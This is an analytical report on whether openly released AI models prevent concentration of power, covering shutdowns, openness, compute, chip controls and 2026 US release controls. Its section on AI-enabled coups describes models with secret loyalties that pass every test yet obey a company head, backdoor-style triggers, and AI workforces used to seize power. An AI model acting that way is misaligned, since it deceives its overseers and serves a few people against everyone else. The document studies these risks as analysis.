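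Protest remained possible under surveillance. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against COVID restrictions, often holding blank sheets of paper. Police traced some of them using phone location data and cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, but it made no political concessions, and the protesters formed no lasting organisation.

### Shutdowns and protests since 2024

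Governments that can't censor particular messages can turn off the network. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, the highest number it had recorded. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedoms, reported in November 2025 that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row. Conditions worsened in 28 of the 72 countries it assessed and improved in 17. Neither report measures how much these controls strengthen rulers, and governments may impose shutdowns because they are already in trouble.

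Shutdowns are expensive because businesses, banks and officials use the same networks as protesters. Russia has tried to reduce this cost. From May 2025, many of its regions repeatedly cut mobile internet, officially to hinder Ukrainian drones. Meanwhile, the government prepared lists of approved sites that would keep working during shutdowns. It also restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram and required sellers to install a state-backed messaging app on new phones.

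In Nepal, an attempt to restrict access to social media helped bring down the government. On 4 September 2025, officials ordered 26 platforms blocked, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, because the companies had not registered with the state. Young people were already using social media to attack corruption and the luxuries of politicians' children. They held mass protests on 8 September, and police killed at least 19 people. The prime minister resigned the next day as crowds burned government buildings. Protesters then used Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to debate who should lead an interim government. Their choice, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, took office on 12 September after talks with the president and the army.

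A similar movement began in Madagascar later that month but had a different outcome. People protested over water and power cuts, partly organising online. In October an elite army unit sided with the protesters, the president fled, and the unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, became president. In both countries, phones helped people without a formal organisation to challenge a government quickly, but the army's decisions did much to determine who replaced it.

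In Iran, the security forces stayed loyal to the government. Protests over the collapsing currency spread across the country at the end of December 2025, and on 8 January 2026 the government cut almost all internet access and many phone connections. Its forces killed thousands of people over the following days, and the blackout made it hard for protesters to coordinate or show the world what was happening. Some Iranians got videos out through smuggled terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The government jammed the signals and searched homes for the terminals, and SpaceX, an American company, controlled whether the service worked at all.

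## The claim that open AI prevents concentration

A downloaded AI model keeps running on someone's own computer whatever its maker later decides, whereas a Starlink terminal is useless if SpaceX switches off the service. Supporters of open release think this can stop a few companies or governments from controlling AI. Critics reply that people need much more than a copy of a model, and that a few companies still hold most of the rest.

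### Degrees of openness

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mainly of a large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model on huge amounts of text. They can then share the trained model to different degrees.

| Type of release | What users get | What the maker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access through a service | Answers from a model on the company's computers | Watch how people use the model, refuse customers, change or withdraw the model |
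| Open weights | The trained parameters, to download, run and modify | Set licence terms, keep the training data secret, withhold the next model |
| Full release | The weights, training data, code and documentation | Withhold the next model |

A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of open-weight models. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that makes such models. They also point out that the maker can no longer see how people use the model, and that users can remove its safeguards.

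Weights alone do not let anyone rebuild a model. In *Open vs. Closed*, Jay Stanley (2025) of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) suggests a stricter standard, under which a model is fully open if another researcher could use the same data and methods to produce more or less the same model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes models of this kind. The Open Source Initiative's definition is slightly looser. It requires that anyone can use, study, modify and share the system, but accepts a detailed description of the training data in place of the data (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*).

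Most people who talk about "open-source AI" mean models that are only partly open. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but its licence required the largest technology companies to get permission to use them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a permissive licence and described its training methods, but did not release its training data. The typical open model has also become less open over time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

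### The argument

Supporters state the claim in various ways. A careful version has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will give large economic, military and political advantages to those who can use it.
2. If a few organisations control all the best models, they can use these advantages against everyone else or decide who may share them.
3. Once the weights of a capable model are public, many groups can run and modify it, and nobody can take it back.
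4. With such models, outsiders can do enough of what the leading organisations do to compete with them, check their claims and refuse their terms.
5. Therefore, as long as developers keep releasing capable models, no small group can use AI to dominate the rest.

This argument only requires open models to be good enough for outsiders to manage without closed ones, even if the best closed models are better. A more modest version, which is much easier to defend, concludes that open release makes domination less likely.

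Few people dispute that developers can't recall published weights. The main disagreement is over whether the weights alone let outsiders compete, since they also need complements such as computing power (compute), data, skilled engineers and a way to reach customers. In terms of the contest function, open weights let a small group enter, but a rival with the same weights and a thousand times the compute may still win nearly every time. The conclusion also depends on developers continuing to release their models, which they will do only while it suits them or their governments.

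### From permission to public funding

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued that proposals to license the development of large models would concentrate power. He compared a model to a general-purpose computer, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator who insisted on such a guarantee would have to limit full access to a few approved organisations, while everyone else used weaker products based on the model. Howard expected those organisations to use their advantage to gain still more power.

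A year later, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an accompanying letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that open release would prevent a small number of companies from holding all the power. He also said it suited Meta, because the company did not make its money by selling access to models and he didn't want to depend on a rival's technology as Meta had depended on Apple's phones.

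Zuckerberg's answer to fears of misuse is hard to reconcile with his claim that open AI prevents the concentration of power. He argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could hold off bad actors because they would have more compute. But a government could use the same advantage against peaceful opponents. If compute decides who wins when both sides have the model, open release leaves the existing imbalance in place.

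Meta's commitment also proved conditional. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it released. The following month, Ben Brooks of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center criticised Meta and OpenAI for keeping their most capable models closed. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, he warned of a "digital feudalism" in which people rely on services they cannot "meaningfully inspect, adapt, or control".

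Also in August 2025, Stanley (2025) asked in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* whether language models were more like Orwell's tanks or his muskets. He had seen ChatGPT as a tank when it appeared in 2022. Three years later he was less sure, because more companies could build models and some useful ones ran on ordinary computers. In his worst case, one company or a handful would control the models that everyone used. They could filter what people learned, refuse service to those they disliked and collect users' private conversations. He thought this could happen even if AI stopped improving.

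Stanley proposed three tests for telling which way the technology is going:

- Can many organisations train the models people want, or does training become "big science", like building a particle collider?
- Can people run those models on their own hardware?
- How healthy are open models and open research compared with closed ones?

The results could differ if, for example, people could run good models at home but only a few companies could train them.

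By July 2026, the cost of training had become central to the argument. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wrote that a new frontier model (one of the most capable) could cost billions of dollars in all. He feared a "permissioned frontier", where scientists could do leading research only if a few companies let them. His example was a policy under which Anthropic could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism.

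Konwinski proposes a shared research organisation with public and philanthropic money, top scientists, and compute on the scale of the leading companies' projects. He concedes that even a well-funded organisation would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would lead to ideas the companies had overlooked. Howard had mainly asked governments not to forbid open release, whereas Konwinski thinks someone also has to pay for the compute. Critics had been arguing something close to this since 2023.

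### What stays closed

In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) examined what people need to build an AI system and offer it to the public, and found that even very open projects usually rented computers from large technology companies. Publishing a model does not give anyone the means to train another one, and developers make many of the most important choices about how a model behaves during training. Publishing a model also does not reduce the cost of serving millions of users. *Open (For Business)* concludes that openness is necessary for a level playing field but cannot create one by itself.

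A large company can gain from giving a model away. Outside developers improve it for free and learn to work with the company's tools, which can then become the industry standard. Some of the companies that open models were supposed to challenge were among those that lobbied hardest for looser rules on these models.

In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025), a former lawyer at Ai2, similarly argued that open models do not break up the group of companies that dominates AI. A company that was first to market, has a famous brand and can spread its costs over many users keeps those advantages when someone else publishes a comparable model. His main concern was that open developers should obey the same copyright and privacy laws as everyone else.

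These are good arguments against relying on open release alone, but they do not show that it makes no difference. In 2023, Widder and colleagues wrote that, with very few exceptions, only a few large technology corporations could create and deploy large models from start to finish. That claim has since weakened, as much younger companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, have trained models that compete with those of the American leaders.

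Defenders reply first that open weights increase competition. Any company with suitable computers can offer an open model as a service, which limits what its maker can charge. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, a newsletter essay, adds that businesses can switch between open tools or modify them without a long contract. It concedes that most people use large models through big cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. But a customer can move the same open weights from one cloud company to another. A customer of a closed model needs the maker's agreement to do this.

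Another reply is that researchers with the weights can look inside a model for hidden bias or censorship. DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government suppresses, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, so the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to discuss them. Stanley cautions that no one knows how completely such retraining works. If a developer removes a subject from the original training data, there is little for anyone to restore, and few makers of open models now publish that data.

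The best reply may be that open models leave users free to change suppliers. A business can keep using a version of an open model that it likes, whereas the maker of a closed model can change it overnight. The business can also keep confidential data on its own machines. This freedom also helps customers who stay with a closed service, because a supplier that knows they could leave has less room to raise prices or impose conditions. However, these benefits mostly concern commercial power. A company may pay less if it can change its AI supplier, but its ability to switch does not give citizens a new way to block a government's decision or remove the people who made it.

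### Open models in late 2026

The results are most encouraging for supporters on the third of Stanley's tests, how open models compare with closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year later, the gap was still a matter of months on some important tasks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party gave an example from computer security in a joint report that November. In September, an unnamed American developer had found that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

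Western companies also publish large models. In late October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85% (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, December 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

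Amazon's release of Ergo fits the critics' account of corporate motives. Amazon rents out computers on which customers can run open models, and it is a major investor in Anthropic, so it can earn money whether a customer chooses Ergo or Claude. But Ergo still gives that customer another way to avoid depending on Anthropic.

The makers of popular open models have changed considerably. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to trace 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of the total. When the researchers counted only models less than a year old, to exclude automatic downloads of outdated ones, the split for the year to August 2025 was very different:

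| Source of the model | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| Individuals with no known affiliation | 33.8% |
| International and online groups | 23.8% |
| Chinese organisations | 17.1% |
| American organisations | 15.8% |

This is less of a dispersal than it looks, because many individuals and online groups publish adapted versions of other developers' models. One group that converts models to run on home computers accounted for 16.4% of downloads. The original developers still decide what those models can do, even though the group's members decide which ones are easy to use. Longpre and colleagues warn that the success of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models may be the start of a new concentration led by Chinese companies.

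### Who uses open models and who gets paid

Download counts are also a poor measure of how much people use a model, because a company may download it once and serve millions of customers. Airbnb, the short-term rental company, runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), these models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither it nor Airbnb has paid any Chinese developer.

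Spending figures understate how widely people use open models, and usage figures overstate how much the developers of open models earn. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue compared usage and spending in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Closed models processed about 80% of the text and cost six times as much on average. At those prices, they would receive 96% of the spending (80 × 6 = 480, compared with 20 × 1 = 20 for open models). Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter a poor sample of the market, and the figures are more than a year old. But the broad pattern is plausible, since most of what users pay for an open model goes to whoever owns the computers it runs on.

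The need for funding is a problem for the claim that open release prevents concentration. Closed developers can spend their revenue on training the next model, while open developers need another source of money. Meta had advertising and Amazon has its cloud business. The House committees found that leading Chinese developers lose a great deal of money and depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute.

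The committees see this support as part of a strategy to make other countries dependent. China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees compare this to the cheap equipment that American phone companies bought from the Chinese company Huawei for years before Congress created a $5 billion programme to replace it. They want the United States to develop its own open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

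The two Republican chairmen behind the report want to restrict Chinese technology, so their account of the danger deserves some caution. Alibaba can't switch off the model that Airbnb runs, and running it on American servers greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will reach China. But a developer could hide unwanted behaviour in the weights, and only the developer decides whether to publish the next version and on what terms. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it had built into a larger system would take six months. Open weights give DoorDash that time, because the old model keeps working, but the change would still be expensive.

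### Running a model at home

To run a model themselves, people first need a computer with enough memory to hold its parameters. Engineers can store each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality. A model with 7 billion parameters then needs about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits easily in an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Larger models need much more.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights at four bits each |
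|---|---|---|
| Smallest version of Meta's first LLaMA (2023) | 7 billion | 3.5 GB |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 375 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB |
| Z.AI's planned GLM-5.5 | 3 trillion | 1,500 GB |

A university or a medium-sized company can buy the machines needed to run Mistral Large 4, but few households can. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since others lack the compute and expertise to run and adapt them. Small newspapers and opposition parties face the same obstacle. They can rent computers to run these models, but the owner of the computers can refuse to rent to them.

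Small models that fit on a laptop have improved greatly, and most people who run them rely on a free program called llama.cpp or on applications built around it. The Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 so that people could run LLaMA without expensive chips. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) identifies who wrote 7,681 changes that the project had accepted by March 2026. Individual volunteers contributed about 65% of the changes in the first months but about 30% by 2026. Companies and the project's core team contributed most of the rest.

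In February 2026, Gerganov and his core team joined Hugging Face. The company runs the main website for finding open models, now employs the maintainers of llama.cpp, the main program for running them, and helped write the tools that convert models between the two formats. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has also become more influential. By 2026 it was writing about half the changes to a part of llama.cpp meant to work with any brand of graphics chip, and at least one of its additions works only on Nvidia chips.

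Lee and colleagues call this "capture", which may be too strong. Anyone can legally copy llama.cpp and develop it separately, and they report no case in which Hugging Face used its position to exclude a model or a user. Hugging Face also reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia so that no single investor would dominate it. The more realistic risk is that an independent version would lack the experienced engineers needed to keep up with new models and chips. Model makers themselves wrote under 7% of the changes that made their models run on llama.cpp.

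### Chips and the next open model

Stanley's question about who can train models has the least encouraging answer. The Chinese companies that make most of the leading open models depend on American companies for advanced chips and the outputs of closed models.

Distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one, saves developers much of the effort of working out good answers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that they describe increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The House committees say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the answers. If distillation explains much of how open models have stayed close to closed ones, then closed developers can widen the gap by preventing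 it, and they may already have begun to. According to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems in July 2026 despite the company's limited compute. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes accusations that Moonshot had distilled American models and used Nvidia chips it was not allowed to have. In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that showed Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*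 (Stan, 2026) notes that Moonshot disputes the documents.

Chinese companies could also use the chips legally by renting compute from data centres in other countries, which American law did not prevent. Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in Europe in early November (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). BIS (2026), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, announced a rule on 15 November to close this gap. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parents. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

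Moonshot then dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The market price in late November for one of Nvidia's best chips was about $7.19 an hour, so $150 million would rent roughly 2,400 of them for a year. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company usually has six months between major releases, but that the gap could grow to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign compute.

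Longer intervals between releases would widen the average gap between open and closed models, even if each new open model were no further behind at release. Suppose every major Kimi release matches what the best closed models could do five months earlier, closed models improve steadily, and no other open model is better. With a release every six months, Kimi's lag grows from 5 months to 11 before the next model arrives, and averages 8. With a release every twelve months, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11.

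More efficient designs could offset some of the delay. In late November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters but, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times larger. The rule also doesn't affect Kimi models that people have already downloaded, and Amazon and Mistral can still train new models. But it lets the American government influence how soon the next Chinese open model appears, and American users will have to wait for it too.

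## What the historical cases imply for open AI

American chip controls can delay the next open model, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A ruler's ability to take a technology back is one of four conditions that help explain who gained power from earlier technologies:

- Do many people also hold the scarce complement?
- Do returns to scale favour the largest holder?
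- Do rulers still need the cooperation of many people?
- Can the centre take the technology back later?

Poor Athenians gained a say in government because the fleet needed their labour. Siege artillery was expensive, so it mostly helped kings and large states, and radio needed transmitters, which governments controlled. An open model needs compute, and a few companies own most of what it takes to run the best models at scale, so in this respect open AI resembles siege artillery more than the musket. It does have one advantage over the musket for small groups, because musketeers needed drill before they were much use in battle, whereas a model already contains much of the skill its users lack.

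Home hardware is also improving. Stanger (2026) reports in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that Nvidia and Microsoft announced a laptop chip in May 2026 that can run a model with 120 billion parameters. She warns that owning the machine may not give users control over an AI agent, because a vendor that writes the agent's permissions and can revise them still controls what the agent does.

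Rulers have often made political concessions to people they needed and couldn't easily replace, as Britain did when it extended the vote in 1918. Soviet soldiers, however, gained no political rights. People whom a ruler doesn't need have even less bargaining power. Governments today still depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Advanced AI could reduce that dependence, and releasing it openly would do little to prevent this.

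The historical cases suggest that governments would find it harder to withdraw open weights than to control the training of new models. Ottoman sultans could not disarm their villages while still hiring musketeers from them, and no German ruler could suppress Luther's pamphlets while printers elsewhere kept copying them. France, however, limited printing in Paris to a small number of firms. Open weights resemble the pamphlets because people in many countries hold copies. Training a new model is more like printing in Paris because it requires large data centres that a government can find and license.

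The comparison with muskets is weakest on returns to scale. A soldier could fire only one musket at a time, so a king with a thousand muskets had to find, feed and pay a thousand men to use them. An organisation with a thousand times as much compute as its rival can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model without recruiting anyone.

### The same model with a thousandfold gap in compute

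An organisation with 8,000 advanced chips has a thousand times as many as a group with eight, and the largest companies have far more. If both sides run the same model and only compute matters, the contest function puts the larger side's odds of winning at 1,000^m to 1, which is only about 2 to 1 when m is 0.1. The table shows how often the larger side wins against one small holder and against a hundred of them.

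| Returns to scale (m) | Against one small holder | Against 100 acting separately | Against 100 pooling their compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 2% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 24% | 76% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% |

The column for separate action uses the many-player formula that Hirshleifer gives. Each contestant's chance of winning is its compute raised to the power m, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all contestants. With m at 0.5, that quantity is about 32 for the larger side and 1 for each of the hundred small holders, so the larger side wins about 32 times in 132.

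When m is below 1, a hundred separate efforts achieve more than one joint effort, because the first units of compute in each effort add the most. This might describe a hundred newsrooms that independently look for evidence of the same abuse, where only one needs to find it for all to benefit. But the formula only gives the chance that the larger side loses. If each of the hundred groups wants to rule, and that chance is 98%, then one of the smaller groups has a 98% chance of taking over.

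When m is above 1, small holders do better by pooling their compute. A thousand of them acting together could match the larger side at any value of m, but they would have to agree on a goal and share the cost, which the towns of the Hanseatic League eventually failed to do. Open weights don't solve this coordination problem. If the small holders stay rivals, *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* suggests that they may lose their independence to a hierarchy.

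With closed models, a small group's chances depend on the supplier. If the supplier serves everyone, the group may be better off than with open weights, because it can pay for a few answers at a time instead of finding machines to run the model. If the supplier refuses to serve the group, the group's usable compute and its chance of winning both fall to zero under this formula. In practice, the group would still have votes, courts and strikes, or an older model. If using an older model halves the group's term in the formula, its chance falls from 33% to 20% when m is 0.1, and from 0.1% to 0.05% when m is 1.

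Open release therefore helps small groups most when returns to scale (m) are low. If a single group with no model gets the same model as the larger side, its chance rises from zero to 33% when m is 0.1, but only to 3% when m is 0.5 and 0.1% when m is 1.

No one has measured m for AI. Developers know a lot about how test scores rise with compute, but those tests don't involve an opponent who is also using AI. The value of m probably varies between contests. A small group might need only one good analysis to expose a fraud, while a campaign to break into thousands of computers could favor whoever can run the most attacks at once. The argument that open models will prevent domination depends on m being low in the contests that decide who governs, and so far its supporters have no evidence that m is low in those contests.

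### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three sources of danger.

One is a workforce of AI systems that obey a single leader. Even dictators rely on other people, who can refuse orders. Soldiers' refusals helped bring down the tsar in 1917 and defeat the coup plotters in Moscow in 1991. If AI-controlled robots and drones replaced the soldiers, a head of state might be able to stage a coup without human supporters, and strikes would lose their force if AI could do the strikers' work. The three researchers don't think a coup would require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept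 other forces from intervening. They also expect governments that can tax AI companies to depend less on ordinary taxpayers. German princes similarly became less dependent on their estates, the assemblies that approved taxes, when they managed their own income better.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order its systems to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. Those models could behave well in every test and still obey the company head once an army had deployed them. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they see a trigger, though in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to detect.

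Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading AI projects, and AI could replace the researchers who now use each project's best models. A handful of executives or officials might then have millions of expert-level AI systems working for them while the public used much weaker ones.

Open release does most to reduce the danger of exclusive access. The three researchers think a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because others could keep it in check. But developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability. Developers will also probably withhold the most dangerous military and hacking abilities. Forethought adds that sharing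 a model may not be enough if only a few people or organizations still have the compute needed to get the best results from it.

Open release helps somewhat against secret loyalties, because outsiders can inspect published weights and compare models from different developers. But Forethought recommends that auditors also see the training data, the code that produced it and records of how the code changed, and few makers of open models publish all of this. Even if they did, an army might use a model that its supplier never published.

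Open release does nothing to prevent a leader from building a loyal AI workforce, and may make it easier. A closed supplier can write limits into a government contract, and the government can't change those terms alone. Open release protects users from their AI supplier, whether the user is a newspaper or a security service. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the American government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on isolated, classified computers without dealing with OpenAI and with "no usage policy to negotiate".

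Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, but current models are inconsistent about related requests. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with 576 requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. Models refused about 24% of requests to take power from others, and 41% when the target was a whole society. Average refusal rates across all 576 requests ranged from 1% to 35% depending on the model, so a user with a choice of models could probably find a compliant one. The requests named no method, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so models might respond differently to a real plot. But plotters using an open model could remove the refusals themselves.

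The case that AI could enable coups rests mostly on argument and imagined scenarios, and it assumes capabilities well beyond those of 2025. The danger from exclusive access is a good reason to share AI widely, but guarding against a loyal AI workforce requires other measures, such as rules that prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to seize power.

### Misuse and the demand for a stronger state

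Wide access could also concentrate power by frightening people into accepting more state control. Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some future invention might make mass destruction so easy that civilisation would probably not survive under present institutions. A few people would use it even if nearly everyone behaved well. If 100 million people had the means to kill thousands and one in 10 million wanted to, there would be ten attackers. Bostrom thought states might need extremely effective preventive policing, perhaps with constant surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global government to stop every attacker. He acknowledged that such powers could lead to tyranny.

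Bostrom was describing what a society might need to survive. Saying that voters would accept it after an attack goes further, but people have turned to stronger rulers before. A revolt by armed farmers in Massachusetts helped persuade American politicians to create a stronger central government, and many Afghans at first welcomed the Taliban because they removed the militia commanders. A single terrible misuse of an open model could have a similar effect, even if most people used such models harmlessly.

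Some dangerous knowledge was already spreading in 2025. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it tested the model for practical biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that the best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts. Someone would still need a laboratory and the patience to use it to make a weapon, so these scores may overstate the danger. But they are evidence against the idea that keeping the best models closed keeps such knowledge scarce.

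Supporters of open release reply that defenders get access too. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model could delay defenders more than attackers. A government or criminal gang that can't download the model may steal it, distil it or use a foreign one, while a volunteer who maintains important software may have none of these options.

In his model, each group finds a substitute at a random time. If it does so at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release would raise the group's chance of having the capability by then by the same amount. In his baseline, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers need a little over one year on average (λ = 0.95) and defenders nearly a year and a half (λ = 0.70). Release would therefore raise the attackers' chance of having the capability after one year by 39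 percentage points and the defenders' by 50.

But amateurs with no other way to get the capability gain the most, because their chance of getting it rises from roughly zero to 100%. They are the people Bostrom worried about, so the reply is stronger against foreign spies and organised criminals than against lone attackers. It also depends on whether defenders can turn access into protection. A programmer may fix a security hole in a day, but a vaccine against a new disease takes much longer to make and distribute.

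Commey compares four release policies, from tightly controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, and finds conditions under which each is best. How often each policy is best depends strongly on the range of values he allows, and he assumed the rates above instead of measuring them. In computer security, defenders probably often gain more from open release than sophisticated attackers do. The case for open release is much weaker for biological weapons, because a few successful amateurs could do immense harm.

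### Control of releases in the United States in 2026

The American government began to tighten its control over AI in 2026 without waiting for a catastrophe. In April, Anthropic judged that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger thinks this may have been responsible, but objects that a single company made such an important decision without public deliberation. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing (HSF Kramer, 2026).

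Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

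David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible, but it is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The department most likely relied on a type of letter that takes effect immediately, without a public rule or comment period.

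In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press reported. After a review, the department lifted its remaining restrictions on 30 June (date from Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then, the administration had also pressured OpenAI into agreeing to offer GPT-5.6 first to a limited group that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

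In early August, the administration reportedly completed its framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", since companies have seen what export controls can do. That seems fair, because a developer can decline to take part but now knows that the government can take its product off the market in an afternoon.

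These events strengthen one argument for open release. If Fable's weights had been public, the order could not have removed the copies on other people's computers. An order issued before release, however, might have kept the weights from becoming public. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export law better than remote use does, because weights are the technology itself. American export rules have generally exempted published information, so a developer could contest an order against open release. But it might have to keep the model private while the courts decided.

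### Between open and closed

Several proposals try to spread access without publishing everything. Tse and colleagues count the dispersal of power among the benefits of open weights, but say these benefits can't settle whether to release a particular model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose letting developers publish more as they provide better evidence that a model is safe. They acknowledge a practical weakness in this approach, which is that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The more cautious developer then gives up influence without preventing the harm.

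Staged release gives defenders a head start. A developer shares a model with selected defenders, waits while they fix vulnerabilities, and then publishes the weights. In Commey's model, this works only if defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before publication. If defenders finish at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, the probability is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

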